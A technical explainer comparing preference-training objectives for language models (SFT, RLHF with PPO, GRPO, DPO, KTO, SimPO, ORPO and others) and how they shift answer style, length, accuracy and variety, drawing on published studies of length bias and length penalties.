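# How the Choice of Preference Objective Affects Style and Content in Language Models

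## The training objectives and how style and content are measured

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of text, which teaches it to predict the next word. Further training, called post-training, then shapes the tone, length and layout of its answers. Post-training needs an objective, which is a formula that turns example answers or ratings into a number that training raises or lowers. Several common objectives differ in how much accuracy, information and variety a model may lose as its style changes. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert argues that the choice among DPO-style objectives matters far less than the base model and the data. This caution applies to any comparison of objectives, though the formula still limits what a model can learn from a given dataset.

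Consider two answers to the prompt "Why does bread dough rise?" Answer A reads: "Yeast ferments sugars in the dough and releases carbon dioxide. Gluten traps the gas, so the dough expands." Answer B opens with "Great question!" and then gives the same two facts as bullet points, with "yeast" and "gluten" in bold. The greeting, bullets and bold type are style attributes, which are properties of expression that can change while the facts stay the same. The facts about yeast, gas and gluten are substantive content. Because A and B differ only in style, they form a style-only pair. Suppose annotators tend to prefer B, so B is the chosen response and A the rejected one. The objectives can be compared by how each would train a model on this pair.

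### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) would use B alone, as a demonstration to imitate. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=-\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the demonstration answer, which is $|y|$ tokens long. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The token at position $t$ is $y_t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it in the answer. The model is $\pi_\theta$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ is the probability it gives to the correct next token. Lowering the loss raises those probabilities one token at a time.

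"Great question!" and "carbon dioxide" count equally in this sum. The sum leaves out A, so the loss favors answers like B without indicating that bullets are better than sentences. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small open model, on only the chosen responses from a dataset of human preferences over dialogue. The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses rose together. Training on B would probably make A more likely too, because they share so much wording.

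### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF brings in the comparison through a second model. Annotators compare answers, and a reward model $r$ learns to give each answer a score that agrees with their choices. With $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The formula assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores, and the scores don't show why an answer won.

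The language model then writes its own answers and trains on the scores:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The left term is the average reward of answers the model samples. The right term penalizes drift from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's own answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

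The best-known early use is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which produced OpenAI's InstructGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the human data. The SFT stage used about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations, the reward model about 33,000 with rankings of four to nine answers each, and the reinforcement stage 31,000 with no human labels. The training labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Developers knew from the start that preference training could cause a loss of content, because reinforcement learning lowered the model's scores on public language benchmarks. In one variant, they countered this by adding a term that kept raising the likelihood of ordinary pretraining text.

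The optimiser in that work was PPO, proximal policy optimisation, which maximises, for each token,

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

The ratio $\rho_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better the outcome was than expected. PPO trains another network, about the same size as the language model, to estimate the expected outcome. The clip removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a fraction $\epsilon$ in one round.

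*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, group relative policy optimisation, to do without that network. For each prompt the model samples a group of $G$ answers, and the group serves as its own yardstick:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A_i\big)-\beta D^{i,t}_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big)\right]$$

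The reward of answer $i$ is $r_i$, every token of that answer gets the same advantage $A_i$, and $D^{i,t}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a per-token estimate of the KL divergence.

When the answers in a group differ only in style, dividing by the standard deviation gives a slight stylistic preference the same weight as a strong one. Suppose every answer in a group is correct, and half are plain with a reward of 1.0 while half are bulleted with a reward of 1.2. The mean is 1.1 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the advantages are −1 and +1. They would be the same if the gap between the rewards were 2.0 instead of 0.2. If the reward comes from a program that only checks the final answer, all the rewards in this group are equal, so the advantages are zero and training on the group neither encourages nor discourages bullets.

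The KL term has become optional. *AgentMath* (2025) omits it to make exploration easier, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also omits it. Both train models to solve mathematics problems with tools. Omitting the KL term is riskier when the reward comes from human preferences.

### What the optimum does to a small preference

The RLHF objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, made the starting point of their method:

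$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The ideal model's probability for each answer is the reference probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and divided by $Z(x)$, the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. $Z(x)$ is impractical to compute because it is a sum over every possible answer, but it cancels out of any comparison between two answers to the same prompt.

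If B scores 0.2 more than A and $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds of B against A grow by a factor of $e^{0.2/0.1}=e^2\approx7.4$. If the reference model wrote only these two answers and chose each half the time, the optimal model writes B 88% of the time. If the reference model instead wrote B 20% of the time, the optimal model writes it 65% of the time.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 0.2 means that annotators pick B only 55% of the time. Optimisation at $\beta=0.1$ turns that 55:45 preference into an 88:12 split. With $\beta=0.5$, the odds of B would be only 1.5 to 1, a share of about 60%. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note in their survey, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, that without the KL penalty the optimum places all its probability on the single answer with the highest reward.

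Under the same formula, if the reward depends only on style, the optimum keeps the reference model's proportions among answers in the same style, so accuracy within each style does not change. Overall accuracy can still fall if the reward favors a less accurate style. Suppose the reference model is right in 90% of its plain answers and 80% of its bulleted ones, and writes each kind half the time, for an overall accuracy of 85%. After the shift to 88% bulleted answers, accuracy is about 81%. The loss comes from a link between style and accuracy that was already in the reference model, and measuring accuracy within each style before training would have revealed it.

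### Direct preference optimisation

DPO reaches for the same optimum without a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula above for the reward, which gives $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z(x)$, and put that expression into the Bradley-Terry model. $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers and cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\beta m)\big],\qquad m=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

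The first fraction is the probability of the chosen response divided by that of the rejected one under the current model, and the second is the same ratio under the reference model. The difference between their logarithms, $m$, is the margin: how far the gap between chosen and rejected response has widened since training began. The gradient shows what a training step does:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

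Here $\hat r_\theta=\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the implicit reward, and $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction in parameter space that raises a quantity fastest. Training moves against the gradient of the loss, so a step pushes the probability of B up and that of A down. The factor in front, between 0 and 1, gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. When training starts, the model equals its reference, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair has weight 0.5. With $\beta=0.1$, a pair whose margin has reached 20 has a weight of about 0.12.

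For the dough pair, training makes the facts in B more likely and the same facts in A less likely. These effects largely cancel, so the model learns mostly from the greeting and the bullets. The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so it can improve even while the chosen response becomes less likely, an effect called likelihood displacement.

DPO and RLHF have the same optimum only if the data reflect how strong the preference is. With 55 votes for B and 45 for A, the DPO loss is lowest at a margin of 2, the same factor of 7.4 as before. If the dataset has only one label per pair and an automatic judge always picks B, the loss keeps falling as the margin widens, so no finite margin minimizes it. Raheja and Pochhi add that DPO's KL constraint holds only at the optimal solution and does not restrain the model before it gets there. PPO applies its KL penalty to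 every sample.

### Kahneman-Tversky optimisation

KTO does not need pairs. Its data are single answers with a label, desirable or undesirable, and the loss in *KTO* (2024) borrows its shape from Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses against a reference point:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y-v(x,y)\big],\qquad r_\theta(x,y)=\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

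$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,y)-z_0)\big)&\text{if }y\text{ is desirable}\\[2pt]\lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r_\theta(x,y))\big)&\text{if }y\text{ is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

Here $v$ is the value of an answer, and $r_\theta$ measures how much more likely the answer has become since training began. $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are the weights for desirable and undesirable answers, and $\lambda_y$ is the one that applies to the given answer. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the model and the reference model, so an answer counts as a gain only if its probability has risen by more than the model's general drift.

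Sampling fresh answers to measure that drift would be slow, so the usual implementation pairs each prompt in a small batch with the answer to a different prompt, averages the log-ratios of those mismatched answers, and sets the result to zero if it is negative. No gradient flows through $z_0$, but it still affects performance. In the KTO experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 49.5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, when trained without $z_0$ and 53.5% when trained with it.

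In the dough example, KTO would train on B labelled "desirable" and, as a separate item, A labelled "undesirable". If most answers in a batch have bullets, a general shift towards bullets also raises $z_0$, so it improves the objective very little. If the batch has as many plain answers as bulleted ones, the rises and falls roughly cancel, $z_0$ stays near zero, and this safeguard probably has little effect. KTO's gradient also differs from DPO's. It is largest when $r_\theta$ equals $z_0$ and shrinks on both sides, so an answer far on the wrong side has little effect on training, whereas DPO gives a badly misordered pair nearly its full weight. KTO may therefore handle wrong labels better but fail to learn from some hard examples.

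The class weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ correct for imbalance between desirable and undesirable examples. *KTO* recommends choosing them so that $\lambda_D n_D/\lambda_U n_U$ lies between 1 and 1.5, where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of examples in each class. With ten undesirable answers for every desirable one, that means $\lambda_U=1$ and $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15. It recommends a ratio below 1 when avoiding bad output matters more than producing good output, as with toxicity.

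### Three variants of the pairwise loss

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces DPO's logistic loss with the squared distance between the margin $m$ and a target, $\big(m-\tfrac{1}{2\tau}\big)^2$, where $\tau$ serves the same role as $\beta$. The loss rises again once the margin exceeds the target, so a label that always favours B no longer increases the margin without limit.

SimPO drops the reference model and scores an answer by its average log-probability per token:

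$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right]$$

The constant $\gamma$ is the margin by which the chosen response's score must exceed the rejected response's. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) designed *SimPO* to train on the quantity that guides generation, average log-probability. They had found that after DPO, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs.

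ORPO folds the preference into SFT, again with no reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_w)-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right],\qquad \mathrm{odds}_\theta=\frac{P_\theta}{1-P_\theta}$$

$P_\theta$ is the answer's probability computed from its average log-probability per token, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the comparison. The added term penalizes rejected answers, which Hong and colleagues had found that plain SFT does not do.

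### Stored answers and fresh samples

| Objective | Data | Source of the answers | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Demonstrations | Stored | No |
| RLHF with PPO | Comparisons for the reward model, then prompts | Fresh samples from the current model | Yes |
| GRPO | Prompts and a reward model or answer checker | Fresh samples, several per prompt | Only with the KL term |
| DPO, IPO | Pairs | Stored | Yes |
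| KTO | Single labelled answers | Stored | Yes |
| SimPO, ORPO | Pairs | Stored | No |

One dataset can often serve several objectives. A developer with a collection of preference pairs can keep only the chosen responses as demonstrations for SFT, or split each pair into two labelled answers for KTO. *KTO* calls that split naive, since the worse of two good answers ends up with the label "undesirable". The objection applies to a style-only pair, where A would get that label despite being a good answer about dough.

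Stored answers can also come from the model being trained. Meng and colleagues sampled five answers to each prompt from the starting model, scored them with a ranking model, and kept the best and worst as a pair. As training changes the model, these samples become less like the answers it would currently give. *DeepSeekMath* tested how much that matters by fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on its own correct solutions, sampled either once from the starting model or continually from the current one. It reports little difference early in training and a clear lead for fresh samples later on.

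Suppose training on pairs like A and B produces a model that begins every reply with "Great question!", even when the user reports a death in the family. No stored pair contains that reply, so the DPO loss does not penalize it. PPO would sample the reply and score it with the reward model, but this helps only if the reward model gives it a low score.

Stored-data methods are still used because they take little compute and are stable. Lambert lists four open models from the second half of 2025 that use DPO or a close relative: SmolLM 3, Olmo 3, LFM2 and Nemotron 3. Lambert judges that DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one.

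### Measuring quality, length and variety

The most common measure of overall quality is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a human or a model judge prefers one system's answer. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) used a language model, GPT-5-nano, to choose between a trained model's output and a human-written reference, shuffling their order so that position could not affect the result. On a sample of question-answering items, the judge agreed with human annotators 62–80% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 69–77% of the time. A win rate is therefore about as reliable as one person's judgment, and it does not separate style from content.

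Some benchmarks correct for the most obvious bias, a preference for longer answers. AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions, has a length-controlled win rate as well as a raw one. In the results of Meng and colleagues, the correction raised Claude 3 Opus, which gave the shortest answers of the models they listed, from 29.1% to 40.5%, but raised the wordy Llama-3-8B-Instruct only from 25.3% to 26.0%. The correction does not adjust for bold type, bullets or compliments.

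Factual accuracy is the share of answers, or of single claims, that agree with a trusted source. For maths problems, this means an exact match with the known result. Accuracy is harder to measure for open questions. The InstructGPT team counted invented facts in tasks where the source text was available and used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common falsehoods. They acknowledged that these two measures capture only a small part of truthfulness. Accuracy also misses omissions. An answer about why bread rises that mentions yeast but not gluten contains no error but has less content, so coverage of the question must be measured separately.

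Length in tokens is easy to record and easy to misread. B is longer than A, and the excess is greeting and markup.

Variety is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ from one another. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers for each of 500 prompts and scored each set in three ways. A fourth measure, the Vendi score, is also used.

- Lexical diversity, by expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD): the number of different word sequences, here from one to five words long, divided by the number one would expect by chance in text of that length. Without the adjustment, longer answers would look more repetitive merely because they are longer. Karouzos and colleagues file this measure under syntactic diversity.
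- Semantic diversity, by SBERT distance: a model called Sentence-BERT turns each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, and the score is one minus the average cosine similarity between the vectors.
- Logical diversity, by natural language inference (NLI): a classifier estimates, for sentence pairs from the set, the probability $p_{\text{ent}}$ that one sentence implies the other and the probability $p_{\text{con}}$ that it contradicts it. The score is $1-\mathbb{E}[p_{\text{ent}}-p_{\text{con}}]$. It runs from 0, where everything implies everything else, through 1 for unrelated statements, to 2 for outright contradiction.
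- The Vendi score: an effective number of distinct answers. One builds the table of similarities between all $n$ answers, divides it by $n$, and takes the exponential of the Shannon entropy of its eigenvalues. Identical answers score 1, and $n$ answers with nothing in common score $n$. The result depends on the similarity measure that goes into the table.

A set of answers like A and B would score fairly well on EAD but poorly on SBERT distance and NLI, because the answers give the same message in different words. If style training lowers only EAD, the model's phrasing has become less varied. If it also lowers the semantic score, the range of content has probably narrowed too, and that kind of mode collapse is worse for readers. A higher score isn't always better, because sixteen answers that contradict one another about dough would score very high on logical diversity even though most of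 them would be wrong.

### Where style and content overlap

The dough example was designed to separate style from content cleanly. Two facts don't need bullets, but twelve steps for replacing a brake cable should be numbered so that a mechanic can look away and find their place again. Running those steps together in one paragraph makes the answer worse, even if it keeps every fact. A warning is more useful at the top of the instructions than at the bottom. Removing "probably" changes a claim, even though the word can seem like a matter of tone.

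Sometimes the user's instructions determine whether an answer's length is a mistake. One instruction in the InstructGPT work was to answer in two paragraphs or less, and labelers recorded whether each answer followed such constraints. A third paragraph would break that instruction, but without it the extra paragraph might be welcome detail or padding.

Preference datasets can also mix style with content. In *Direct Image-to-Modern Vietnamese Translation of Han-Nom Manuscripts via Multimodal RLHF Preference Alignment*, Vo, Nguyen and Ha (2026) created rejected translations through deletion, mistranslation, synonym substitution and stylistic weakening. The preference label does not record whether a translation was rejected for a missing line or for flat style, and in poetry, rhythm is part of what a translator must carry over. The DPO model scored 0.65 on BLEU-4, which relies on exact four-word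 matches, and 0.88 on BERTScore, which compares meaning. Vo and colleagues attribute the gap to valid paraphrases, so a reader who saw only the BLEU-4 score could mistake a difference in style for an error in content.

A usable rule is that two versions differ only in style if a reader would get the same answers to their questions from both and could do the same task equally well with either. By that rule, the greeting in B is style in any context, while its bullets are style for bread but more than style for the brake cable. A judge is right to prefer the numbered brake instructions, so a higher win rate after formatting training could mean that the answers became more useful or merely more pleasing.

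## Longer answers under RLHF and DPO, and what length penalties change

Length is the style attribute researchers have studied longest as a cause of higher win rates without better content. Early RLHF teams noticed that answers grew longer during training, and most attributed this to a quirk of PPO. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of PPO's improvement remained among answers of similar length.

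### How much of PPO's gain came from length

The experiments used 7-billion-parameter Llama models trained on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgments of long answers to open questions. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange and uses upvotes as a proxy for preferences. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model was instructed to write both a better and a worse reply.

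To separate length from everything else, they sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after PPO within each bin:

$$\text{gain at equal length}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\big(\bar r_b^{\,\text{PPO}}-\bar r_b^{\,\text{SFT}}\big)$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ from both models together, $N$ is the total, and $\bar r_b$ is a model's average reward in that bin. If PPO only moved answers into longer bins, this sum would be zero.

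| Dataset | Mean tokens before | After PPO | After DPO | Reward gain from PPO | Gain at equal length | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 164 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 248 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 68 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% |

The 2% for WebGPT is unreliable because PPO lengthened those answers so much that few bins held answers from both models. A run with three times the KL penalty kept the mean length at 120 tokens and gave a share of 15.1%, which is probably the better estimate. Stack's share is high because its answers were already near the length limit, so PPO had little room to lengthen them. All these gains are in the learned reward model's scores, so a small gain at equal length could mean that the answers didn't improve, or that they improved but the reward model didn't score them much higher.

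Singhal and colleagues then trained with PPO on length alone, without a reward model. The reward was $1-\big||y|/L-1\big|$, which is highest when the answer has exactly $L$ tokens. With a panel of OpenAI models as judges, the length-only models won 56% of comparisons against the SFT model on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Ordinary PPO won 58%, 58% and 63%.

Length-only PPO must have changed more than the length of the answers. In the same experiment, picking the longest of eight SFT answers had a win rate of only 48% on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though those answers were longer than the ones from length-only PPO. This counts against the explanation that the judges simply liked long answers. Without the KL penalty, the win rate of length-only PPO fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty rules out repetitive padding, so the model has to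 reach its target length by being more descriptive.

One of their WebGPT samples shows both kinds of growth. Asked which mixture a strong magnet will separate, the model before PPO chose paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminum nails, then spent a paragraph explaining why each of the other options fails. The correction is substantive, but most readers could do without much of the explanation.

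### Where the preference for length comes from

In the preference data, the longer answer was preferred only slightly more often than the shorter one, in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. Yet among answers to the same WebGPT question, the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72. Singhal and colleagues tracked the model's predictions during training and found that it learned little from most pairs. Its confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer answer.

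This suggests that the reward model is the main source of the growth in length, and experiments with changes to PPO support this. A stronger KL penalty, rescaled rewards and an explicit length penalty all tended to shorten answers relative to ordinary PPO, but the answers were still longer than before training. With the length penalty, training converged on only one dataset, RLCD, where the mean answer length fell from 94 tokens to 72 and the answers won 44% of comparisons with those from ordinary PPO.

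Changing the data worked better on one dataset, Stack. Singhal and colleagues dropped pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each size of length gap, which moved the correlation between reward and length from 0.55 to −0.09. PPO with this reward model produced answers of 148 tokens, shorter than the SFT model's 203, and these answers beat those from ordinary PPO in 57% of comparisons. The same balancing left the WebGPT reward model with 52.6% accuracy, close to chance, and barely changed the correlation on RLCD.

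By contrast, a harmlessness reward model's scores correlated negatively with length (about −0.3), and PPO on those scores did not lengthen answers, perhaps because refusals are both short and harmless. PPO apparently either shifts length in the direction the reward favors or leaves it unchanged.

### DPO lengthens answers without a reward model

DPO also lengthened answers on all three datasets, though less than PPO did. The comparison is loose, since nothing ensured that the two methods moved equally far from the starting model. Still, it is puzzling that DPO lengthens answers at all, because it trains only on stored answers. PPO's reward model repeatedly scores new text, so any bias toward length has many chances to affect training.

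In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on dialogues from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH) and on summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR). In HH, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7; in TL;DR, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long on average as those in the datasets, and many had lengths that rarely occur in the training data. Smaller values of $\beta$, which allow more drift from the reference model, gave longer answers.

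Park and colleagues then computed DPO's implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, on answers from the preference dataset and on the trained model's own samples. The reward had little or no correlation with length on the dataset answers, but length explained 30–46% of its variance on the model's samples. A developer who checked the reward only on the dataset would have seen almost no sign of a length bias.

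### Why a sum over tokens depends on length

The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and so is the implicit reward:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}=\beta\,|y|\,\bar d(y)$$

Here $\bar d(y)$ is the average change in log-probability per token. Length enters as a factor.

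When the trained model samples the text itself, the expected value of each term, given the text before it, is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions. A KL divergence is never negative, so on average each extra token adds to the implicit reward or leaves it unchanged. If the average term is 0.05 and $\beta$ is 0.1, a 100-token sample has an implicit reward of 0.5 and a 200-token sample has one of 1.0. This doesn't necessarily hold for stored answers, because training may have lowered the probability of their tokens.

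This explains at least some of the contrast that Park and colleagues found. It also means the 30–46% figure overstates the bias somewhat, since a model that had changed only its vocabulary would show some correlation too. The doubling in sample length is firmer evidence of the bias.

The sum also distorts the margin in training pairs. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 0.02 per token and that of the rejected response by 0.01. If the chosen response has 200 tokens and the rejected one 100, the margin is $4-1=3$. With the lengths swapped, the margin is $2-2=0$, and the DPO loss on the pair is the same as before training.

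The distortion reverses when both responses have become less likely. If the log-probability per token changes by −0.01 for the chosen response and −0.02 for the rejected one, the margin is $-2+2=0$ when the chosen response is the longer of the two and $-1+4=3$ when it is the shorter. The formula therefore ties the reward to length, but whether training pushes toward longer or shorter responses depends on the data and on how far training has gone.

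### What SimPO and SamPO do about the sum

SimPO removes the factor $|y|$ by averaging over tokens. It has no reference model, so it averages $\log\pi_\theta$ itself rather than the change since training began. In the example, swapping the lengths would make no difference if the per-token averages stayed the same. But dividing by length also gives each token of a 50-token answer four times the weight of a token in a 200-token answer, so training pushes harder on the wording of short answers, whether it is raising or lowering their probability.

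SamPO, which Lu and colleagues proposed in 2024, keeps DPO's reference model and its sum but uses the same number of tokens from both responses:

$$m_{\text{SamPO}}=\sum_{t\in S_w}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid\cdot)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,t}\mid\cdot)}-\sum_{t\in S_l}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid\cdot)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,t}\mid\cdot)},\qquad |S_w|=|S_l|=\min(|y_w|,|y_l|)$$

$S_w$ and $S_l$ are random sets of token positions, and the dot stands for the prompt and the preceding tokens. For the pair with 200 and 100 tokens, SamPO keeps all of the shorter response and a random half of the longer one. The expected margin is then $2-1=1$ whichever response is longer. The sampling adds noise because a training step may leave out the tokens that state the fact on which the two answers differ.

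Both methods correct how the objective is calculated but don't change the preference data. If annotators tended to choose long answers, the model can still learn to write long answers from that data.

### A length term in the DPO loss

Park and colleagues went after the preference itself. They subtracted a charge of $\alpha$ per token from the reward in the RLHF objective and then followed the same steps that lead to DPO. The result, which later work calls R-DPO, has one extra term:

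$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta m+\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)\Big]$$

The extra term penalizes length despite its plus sign because it raises the margin from the start for pairs in which the chosen response is longer, so the model learns less from them. With $\alpha=0.01$ and a chosen response 50 tokens longer than the rejected one, the pair's weight at the start of training falls from 0.5 to about 0.38. If the chosen response is 50 tokens shorter, the weight rises to about 0.62.

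At the ideal solution, the penalty multiplies each answer's probability by $\exp(-\alpha|y|/\beta)$ before normalization. With $\alpha=0.01$ and $\beta=0.1$, ten extra tokens cut an answer's odds to about 37% of what they would otherwise be.

The penalty brought answer lengths back close to the SFT model's. To judge quality, Park and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 256 answers per setting with the preferred answers in the dataset. Penalized models with a small $\beta$ wrote answers about as long as unpenalized models with $\beta=0.5$, and at that length their win rates were close to 20% higher on HH and 15% higher on TL;DR.

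This comparison changes both the penalty and $\beta$. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) reexamined the results, comparing runs with the same $\beta$. On TL;DR at $\beta=0.05$, the penalty lowered the win rate from about 0.56 to about 0.45. With 256 answers per setting, that drop is roughly two and a half standard errors, although Park and colleagues had called it insignificant. GPT-4 tends to favor long answers, which may explain some of the drop.

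The penalty looks better on HH. In a longer run at $\beta=0.1$, ordinary DPO nearly doubled its answer length and reached its best win rate within the first tenth of an epoch. After that, its answers only got longer and the model drifted further from the reference model. The penalized run improved steadily over two epochs and ended with a higher win rate, answers little more than half as long, and less than 40% of the KL divergence. Park and colleagues suspect that length had been an easy way to lower the loss, and that without it the model had to learn harder features of the data.

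A constant penalty per token also assumes that each extra token inflates the reward by the same amount. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, tested this by training a small network to predict a reward model's score from answer length alone. The fitted curve rose steeply for short answers, flattened for longer ones and in some cases dipped for the longest. Where the curve is flat, a linear penalty keeps growing even though the bias does not. Their method instead trains the reward model so that its scores are uncorrelated with the fitted curve.

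The more basic difficulty is that longer answers are sometimes better. Lamparth and colleagues cite experiments in which Bu and colleagues (2025) tried two ways of removing the effect of length on a reward model's scores. Both methods lowered the model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where annotators had good reason to want a longer answer.

### A penalty that shortened answers and lowered accuracy

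Losing useful detail is the cost one would expect from a length penalty. Lamparth and colleagues found a less expected one. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The reward was

$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{|y|}{100}$$

where $r$ comes from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model that stayed frozen throughout. With $\lambda=8$, every 100 tokens cost 8 points of reward. They ran $\lambda$ at 0, 4 and 8 with four random seeds each. All twelve runs lasted 600 steps, with four sampled answers per prompt, a limit of 256 tokens per answer and a KL coefficient of 0.02. Training updated small added matrices (a method called LoRA) instead of all the model's weights.

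They tested factual accuracy with 1,000 open-ended trivia questions from TriviaQA. The model had to give an answer and the probability that it was right, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether it matched the reference answer. They also used 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

| Measure | Before training | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=4$ | $\lambda=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
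| Mean answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Expected calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, computed over ten bands of confidence. AUROC is the chance that a random correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a random wrong one, so 0.5 means that stated confidence doesn't help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

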